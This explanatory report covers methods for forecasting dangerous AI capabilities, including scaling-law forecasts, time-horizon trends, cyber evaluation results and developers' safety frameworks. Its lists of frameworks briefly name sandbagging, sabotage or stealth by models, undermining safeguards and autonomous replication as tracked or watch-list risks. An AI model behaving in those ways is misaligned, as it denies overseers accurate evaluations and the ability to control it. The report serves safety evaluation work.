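Forecasts of this kind can become unreliable when the target model used much more compute than the models behind the forecast. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia models to forecast the largest one's success rate on school maths problems. That model took 2.2 × 10²² operations to train, and they repeated the forecast with weaker and weaker sets of models. Forecasts from compute were useful only if the strongest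 model in the set was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the logarithm of the success rate was off by around 10%. If the true rate is 5%, this error gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

They also studied cases where a model gets many attempts and needs only one success, as an attacker might. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the compute of the strongest model in the set had to be within a factor of about 30 of the target's, and the errors were larger.

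The researchers also based forecasts on the probability that a model assigned to a correct solution written in advance. The relationship between this probability and the success rate was very stable, and they could estimate it from models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But these forecasts were about as accurate as the others, and anyone forecasting a future model's success rate would first have to predict the probability.

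### Borrowing other developers' models

Few organisations can afford to train a series of models just to make a forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public models from 21 families. Some families get much more ability than others from the same compute, so the paper compares models by a summary of their scores on standard benchmarks rather than by compute.

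They found that three weighted combinations of these scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%. Within a model family, this general score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a harder task from the three combinations.

To test the method, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They tried four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Scores followed a smooth curve on all four, and the predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on compute. For two arithmetic tasks, the researchers used only models trained with less than a quarter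 of the usual compute limit, because too many of the others already had nearly perfect scores.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well, which is better evidence of predictability than a good fit to models that already existed.

Part of the advantage comes from having many models. A single family can easily have a gap where the curve is steep, as GPT-3 may have had, but with dozens of models, a few are likely to fall in that range. The method only works if some of the models score at least slightly above chance.

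Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models' scores to predict GPT-4's average results on two collections of agent tasks. Programming scores were especially informative. Agent tasks resemble a cyberattack more than exam questions do, so this is encouraging. However, the researchers could check their predictions on only one or two strong models per collection, and a good forecast of an average could hide large errors on individual tasks.

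These forecasts also start from the strong model's own scores on standard benchmarks. A developer would have to predict those scores first for a model that does not exist yet. The method is therefore most useful after a model is trained, when a developer could use cheap tests to estimate how it will do on expensive ones.

### Fine-tuning weak models to see what comes next

None of these methods helps much if every available model is at chance and repeated sampling won't work. To make forecasts in this situation, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned weak models on the task they wanted to forecast. Scores began to rise at a higher loss than with ordinary prompting, which means the ability appeared in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in even weaker ones.

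They described this shift with the formula

E = k·(log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives an estimate of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during training, nearly all of which performed at chance without fine-tuning. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much more compute the first capable model used than the strongest model needed for a successful forecast.

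| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× compute |
| School maths problems | 3.9× compute |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3× compute |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9× compute |

Four times the compute is a useful amount of warning, and Anthropic has used the same factor to decide when to repeat its tests. But Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. Under the 2020 scaling law, a difference of 0.1 around a loss of 2.0 corresponds to almost three times the compute. Many of their forecasts were closer than that, but one that just met the standard could be off by almost as much as the warning itself. On the maths problems, one forecast failed even though some made with less compute and some made with more succeeded.

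They also tried the method on a harder programming test, where the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the prediction.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may bring out an ability the model has but does not use when given an ordinary prompt, or it may speed up an internal change that more pretraining would eventually have caused. Both seem plausible, given that some of Zhao and colleagues' models had not learned the answer format and some of Baherwani and colleagues' models could not yet attend to the right parts of the input. A little of the improvement is trivial, since always giving the most common answer in the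 training set gets 2.6% of the maths problems right. Snell and colleagues allow for this separately.

Whichever explanation is right, a weak model that can do a dangerous task after fine-tuning is already a concern, because anyone with its weights can fine-tune it too. A developer using the method would also need examples of the dangerous task to train on, often at least a few hundred. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many different skills.

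### Why many forecasts fail

Multiple-choice exams are popular because they are easy to mark, but their format makes scores harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They checked how closely each question's result followed training compute at every stage of turning the model's raw probabilities into a final score.

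For about 90% of the multiple-choice science questions in one set, the logarithm of the probability that models assigned to the right answer correlated closely with compute (above 0.75). To score such a test, researchers consider only the probabilities of the listed options and rescale them to add up to one. After this step, the correlation was still that close for only 40% of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further.

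A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how much probability it gives the right answers and on how it divides the rest among the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 40% to the right one of four options. It chooses correctly if it gives 20% to each of the others, but incorrectly if it gives 50% to one of them, even though its confidence in the right answer is the same. A forecaster therefore has to predict both.

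Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from smaller models because models with more compute tended to give more probability to both the right and wrong options, perhaps because they had learned what a plausible answer looks like. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and these effects don't reliably cancel out over a whole exam. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. This affects safety testing because the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark uses multiple-choice questions.

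Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see how often the relationship between loss and task scores is regular enough to extrapolate. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

This figure probably makes forecasting look somewhat worse than it is. The last group may follow S-shaped curves, which are regular but hard to extrapolate from the flat part. Some of the apparent lack of trend also comes from testing too narrow a range of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one research team's models showed no trend, but another team's models covered a wider range of losses and showed a clearer one. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods could make more tasks predictable.

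The answer can also depend on which text forecasters use to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different collections of web text. One collection seemed to give better reading-test results for a given loss when they measured loss on web text, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. A developer that changes its training data between models, as most do, can't assume that a curve fitted to its earlier models still applies.

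Models can also have nearly the same loss on the same text and still differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. For each language, one version was trained only on that language and another on some English as well. The two versions ended up with almost the same loss on text in the new language, but their exam scores differed by up to seven percentage points. The versions trained without English had lost most of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

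Separating questions by difficulty may make some irregular tasks easier to predict. Wu and Lo found that scores on hard questions first fell and then rose as models grew, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups began improving together. On several tests, fitting the two groups separately gave better forecasts than fitting a single S-shaped curve. However, Wu and Lo used existing results to work out which questions were hard, and an evaluator with a new test would not have those results.

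### From ordinary benchmarks to dangerous tasks

The forecasts described so far are about exams, puzzles, ordinary programming and general agent tasks. The same methods might work for dangerous abilities, but none of these forecasts tested one. Most of them are also about models straight out of pretraining. This limitation matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning than it did in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after its later training.

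Ruan and colleagues predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting and taking the most common of several answers would help stronger models. But these techniques leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the result provides little evidence of how much a model would gain from further training.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose forecasting the danger more directly. They start from human uplift studies and define uplift, U, as the performance of people with the AI model divided by the performance of people without it. They would then fit a regression of the form

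U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on a benchmark and each β is a weight estimated from past studies. When a developer finishes a new version, it could run the benchmarks and get an estimate of uplift without waiting months for a human study. It would save the human studies for occasional checks and for cases where the estimate passes a preset level. Each type of harm would have its own benchmarks, such as biology exams for biological weapons and exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks.

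Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted such a regression, and there isn't much public data to fit it to. They list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks, only five of which give an uplift ratio. These are the results from Anthropic's studies:

| Task | Model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a plan to acquire bioweapons | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Drafting a plan to acquire bioweapons | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 |
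| Drafting a plan to acquire bioweapons | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 |
| Reconstructing a virus | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |

Stronger models give more uplift on both tasks, as the proposal requires. But a regression with three benchmarks can match three results exactly even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift. The measurements are also noisy. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported an uplift of 2.1 on a bioweapons planning task, well above the 1.5 it later found for the same model.

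The uplift ratio, people's score with AI divided by their score without it, is awkward to forecast. If people score 50% without AI, the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the model is. If they score zero without it, any success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new capability and needs the closest scrutiny, but a linear regression can neither use nor predict an infinite value. Forecasting the two scores separately would avoid this problem.

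Developers would still have to replace the benchmarks regularly. Once the strongest models all score close to 100% on a biology exam, a regression that relies on it will predict the same uplift for each new model even if the real uplift keeps growing.

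## What do trends across successive models show, and when have they broken?

A developer can forecast a new model's abilities from its own smaller training runs. Outsiders rarely have the data for this, but they can test each new model when it comes out, plot its score against its release date and extend the line. In this method, the release date is a proxy for everything that makes models better, including bigger budgets, better algorithms and new kinds of training. If one of these changes, the trend can change too, and outsiders can't predict that from the earlier scores.

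Most benchmarks are poor measures of long-run trends because scores start near zero, climb for a year or two and stop at 100%. Forecasters therefore look for scales with no ceiling, and the best-known one uses human working time.

### Measuring models in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model usually works several times faster.

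The 170 tasks covered software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could mark them all. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 recorded attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, except for 21 tasks whose lengths they estimated themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers scored each try as a success or a failure.

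For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, and h and β are the numbers to be fitted. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the models they tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. For a model with a horizon of 100 minutes, the curve then gives:

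| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 300 minutes | 28% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 12% |

A model can therefore sometimes complete tasks far longer than its horizon. But an attacker can't always exploit this by trying again, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, so repeated attempts made a difference only on the remaining third.

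Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this graph means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. According to the fitted line, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

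### Why the pace is more certain than the level

When METR timed people making fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, so a horizon of two hours is closer to two hours of work by a new hire than to two hours of work by an expert who knows the system.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much such uncertainties matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

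Forecasters can convert such errors into time. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts a predicted date by about five months. At that rate, the gap between contractors and maintainers corresponds to nine to 17 months. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on whether a threat model requires the skill of a competent newcomer or of someone who knows the target system well.

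Errors that affect only some of the models can also change the pace. One possible error, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out, is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less.

### When models outgrow the tasks

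To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that the model usually fails, and METR has struggled to build these fast enough. In January 2026, it expanded its suite to 228 tasks (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

The new tasks changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The new doubling time was within the original margin of error, but METR thought the added tasks probably differed somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

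A few weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest tested, so a small difference in the results can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its public graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

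METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

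The models did much worse at tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress may be faster on the tasks METR can most easily measure. This matters most for forecasts of automated AI research, because deciding what to try is a large part of research.

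### The speed-up of 2024

A trend based on one set of tasks could reflect the choice of tasks more than progress in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reduces this risk by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical model to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit the published results. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two were tested on different benchmarks, provided that overlapping results from other models link those benchmarks.

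The units are arbitrary, and the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135 in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025.

Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. The fitted line steepens in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with extensive reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering.

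The new training method is a plausible cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, and the index bends several months before o1-preview came out. Part of the acceleration METR measured could also come from its scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

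GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so its successors crossed this easy stretch in 2024. But that stretch can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour by then. Progress probably did speed up. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have predicted this from the earlier scores alone.

### How forecasts turned out

In METR's January 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. As a simple check, the table extends this by one year using each doubling time METR had published.

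| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The reported result was about 40 hours, or one work week, so the middle forecast was very close. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Nobody could have known in January which period to use, and that choice changed the forecast by almost a factor of five.

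In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee when she wrote the post, describes a forecast she had made shortly before, in mid-January. She started from the long-run trend and adjusted it upwards in case the recent pace was faster. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of anything above 40 hours. By early March, she was convinced that this was much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. The November figure is close to the top of her range, so her median was too low, but she had considered this outcome possible.

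Others overestimated how fast models would improve in 2025. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, because developers were about to expand reinforcement learning enormously. On that view, models might have reached a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

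Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation also looks too slow. They expected AI models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If models can already do a week's work and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach it around mid-2027.

These few forecasts suggest that a trend can predict progress a year ahead to within a factor of two or three, which is useful for planning. But they all concern general software skill, and evaluators usually need to know about a more specific capability.

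### Trends in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has applied the same method to cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI has experts' actual times for over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results from different years are comparable. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

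In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year at the slower rate and almost six at the faster rate. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. It was close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results.

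A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a slightly slower pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 could complete hacking tasks of about three hours with a 50% success rate, while METR's estimate for software tasks was 12 hours. The two studies used different setups, but METR has also found that time horizons vary widely between fields while growing exponentially in each.

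There is less trend data for biology, because people have to carry out or judge much of the testing. Anthropic's uplift studies on reconstructing a virus, for example, gave results for only three models, too few to fit a useful doubling time.

### The jump of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the 244-page model card was the first that Anthropic had published without making the model commercially available. The company called the model a "leap" in both finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them.

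AISI's independent evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI later repeated the tests with a newer version of Mythos Preview and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

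| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, version tested first | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Full completions went from none to three with the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI also counted steps, and that measure changed much less, from an average of 16 of the 32 steps for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. An evaluator who looked only at completed attacks would have seen a sudden new ability and missed that the previous model already completed half the steps on average. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same pattern for exam scores.

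The ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Whether the model was above the trend depends partly on the measure. AISI's time horizons for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the lines fitted in November and February. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI could not say how far above the lines it was. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

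Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a specialised version of the capabilities index and fits a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have predicted its score for about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

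Much of Mythos Preview's measured gain came from newer or harder tests, including two that require working exploits for real flaws in widely used software. Some people had dismissed the leap because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and that several older benchmarks were too nearly saturated to separate the two models.

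Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and the evidence of a leap in finding them is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, used Mythos Preview on code they had already examined with several other AI tools, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

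Benchmark scores can't show whether Anthropic trained the model specifically to write exploits or the skill came from general improvement in programming and reasoning. The difference matters a lot for forecasting, because a developer that deliberately trains a skill knows to test for it but can be surprised by one that emerges as a by-product of better programming.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability was at most partly emergent. Earlier models could already complete many steps of an attack, and their scores were rising quickly. The best candidate for an emergent capability is the narrower skill of developing exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target. Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely do this and that Mythos Preview often could.

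Later results suggest that the leap was real but that the next gain was smaller. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 36.7% of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack simulations. Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%.

### Putting a date on a danger

To turn a trend into a date, an evaluator has to decide what level of ability would be dangerous, and the date depends heavily on that choice. Someone using AISI's trend in February 2026 would have started from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, doubled it every 4.7 months, and predicted that models could carry out a 20-hour attack by early 2028. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack of that length two months after the estimate.

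Mythos Preview was ahead of AISI's trend, but most of the gap comes from how the trend is defined. AISI's line is for 80% success with 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time with up to 100 million. An attacker who can afford several attempts and a large computing bill would care about the second set of conditions, which the forecast would not have covered even if the trend had held.

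Trends can also make a danger look closer than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. For the strongest models in September 2026, he converts scores on Epoch AI's general index into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

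Naam's comparison depends on how he converts between the two scales, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. That could matter a great deal, because no model can reach 80% success if more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, and Naam's figures give reason to doubt that this still holds.

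Evaluators should trust different trends for different threat models. Hackers can choose targets where it is easy to check whether an exploit works, so results on clean, self-contained tasks are quite informative about hacking. Automating AI research involves vague goals and slow feedback, so the companies' internal data are probably a better guide to it.

Even a reliable trend doesn't show what the new ability will be. In early 2026, METR's and AISI's graphs gave evaluators strong reason to expect models to get much better at hacking within a year. The graphs did not indicate that the largest measured gain would be in writing exploits, that one model would arrive about seven months earlier than the trend predicted, or that a newer version of that model would complete an industrial attack simulation that the first version had failed.

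## How do evaluators choose which dangerous capabilities to test for?

Evaluators mostly choose which abilities to test based on how much harm each could do and how soon models are likely to have it. They judge the harm from threat models, and the timing from trends, forecasts and expert opinion. If an ability could be used to kill thousands of people and the next model might have it, it needs a detailed test and a threshold. If it is just as dangerous but looks years away, evaluators can usually monitor it and focus their effort elsewhere. Once models have the ability, evaluators learn little from testing it again and need a harder test for the next level of danger.

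OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, contain an example of each.

| Ability | Status in September 2026 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | Below the first threshold | Tests frontier models against the threshold |
| Surviving and replicating without human help | Threat model still immature | Keeps it on a watch list |
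| Helping novices make known biological weapons | Treated as reached | Builds harder tests, on designing new agents |

Estimates of timing can change quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the rise to continue, so it began to plan and test as though every new model could reach the level it calls High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Two models are very weak evidence of a trend, but if OpenAI had been wrong, the worst result would have been some unnecessary preparation.

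### What the developers put on their lists

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies of this kind. OpenAI gives the most explicit rules for choosing what to test. It makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
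- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

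Three categories meet the criteria in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The criteria do not include how close models are to having these capabilities. OpenAI considers that later, when it decides which models to test, because the framework covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that OpenAI has not already prepared for.

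Evaluators' choices depend heavily on what they can measure. For example, OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it tracks neither. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that obtaining the materials is a major obstacle anyway. It therefore places both in its Research Categories, a watch list whose other entries are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). A capability can be on this list because nobody can measure it well yet, even if models are close to having it.

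Anthropic has relied more openly on forecasts. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company explained that it chose its priorities using commissioned research, discussions with specialists and other companies, and input from expert forecasters. It set thresholds for AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It listed cyber operations as needing study but set no threshold for them, partly because defenders might use the same abilities, which could make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

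Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds. They cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Those fields include energy, robotics and weapons development, but of these fields Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. It reasons that this work probably suits models' current strengths and is easier to assess than research in other fields, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Ease of assessment is the weakest of these reasons because it has nothing to do with how dangerous the research is.

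Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level. The company applies this method in areas where early research suggested that future models were most likely to pose serious risks, so both severity and timing affect the choice.

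In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that might appear at lower levels of ability. This table compares the three companies' frameworks.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold and lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Watch list | No threshold | Covered with biological and chemical |
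| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Sabotage or stealth by the model itself | Watch list | Threshold | Lower tracked level |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Threshold |

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in the framework OpenAI published in 2023. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, although *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) notes that the company had already rated recent models "medium" for persuasion.

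OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the new criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations. It did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. The most likely one is the requirement for instant or irreparable harm, since a campaign to shift public opinion usually takes time and opponents can respond. It is also difficult to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot.

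thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the argument unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but does not think this excuses OpenAI from testing for it. He also points to the old framework's Critical level, which described content that could convince almost anyone to take action. A model with that ability would be extraordinarily dangerous, whatever society did about ordinary propaganda. This seems a good reason to keep persuasion at least on the watch list, where OpenAI puts other abilities that don't meet its criteria.

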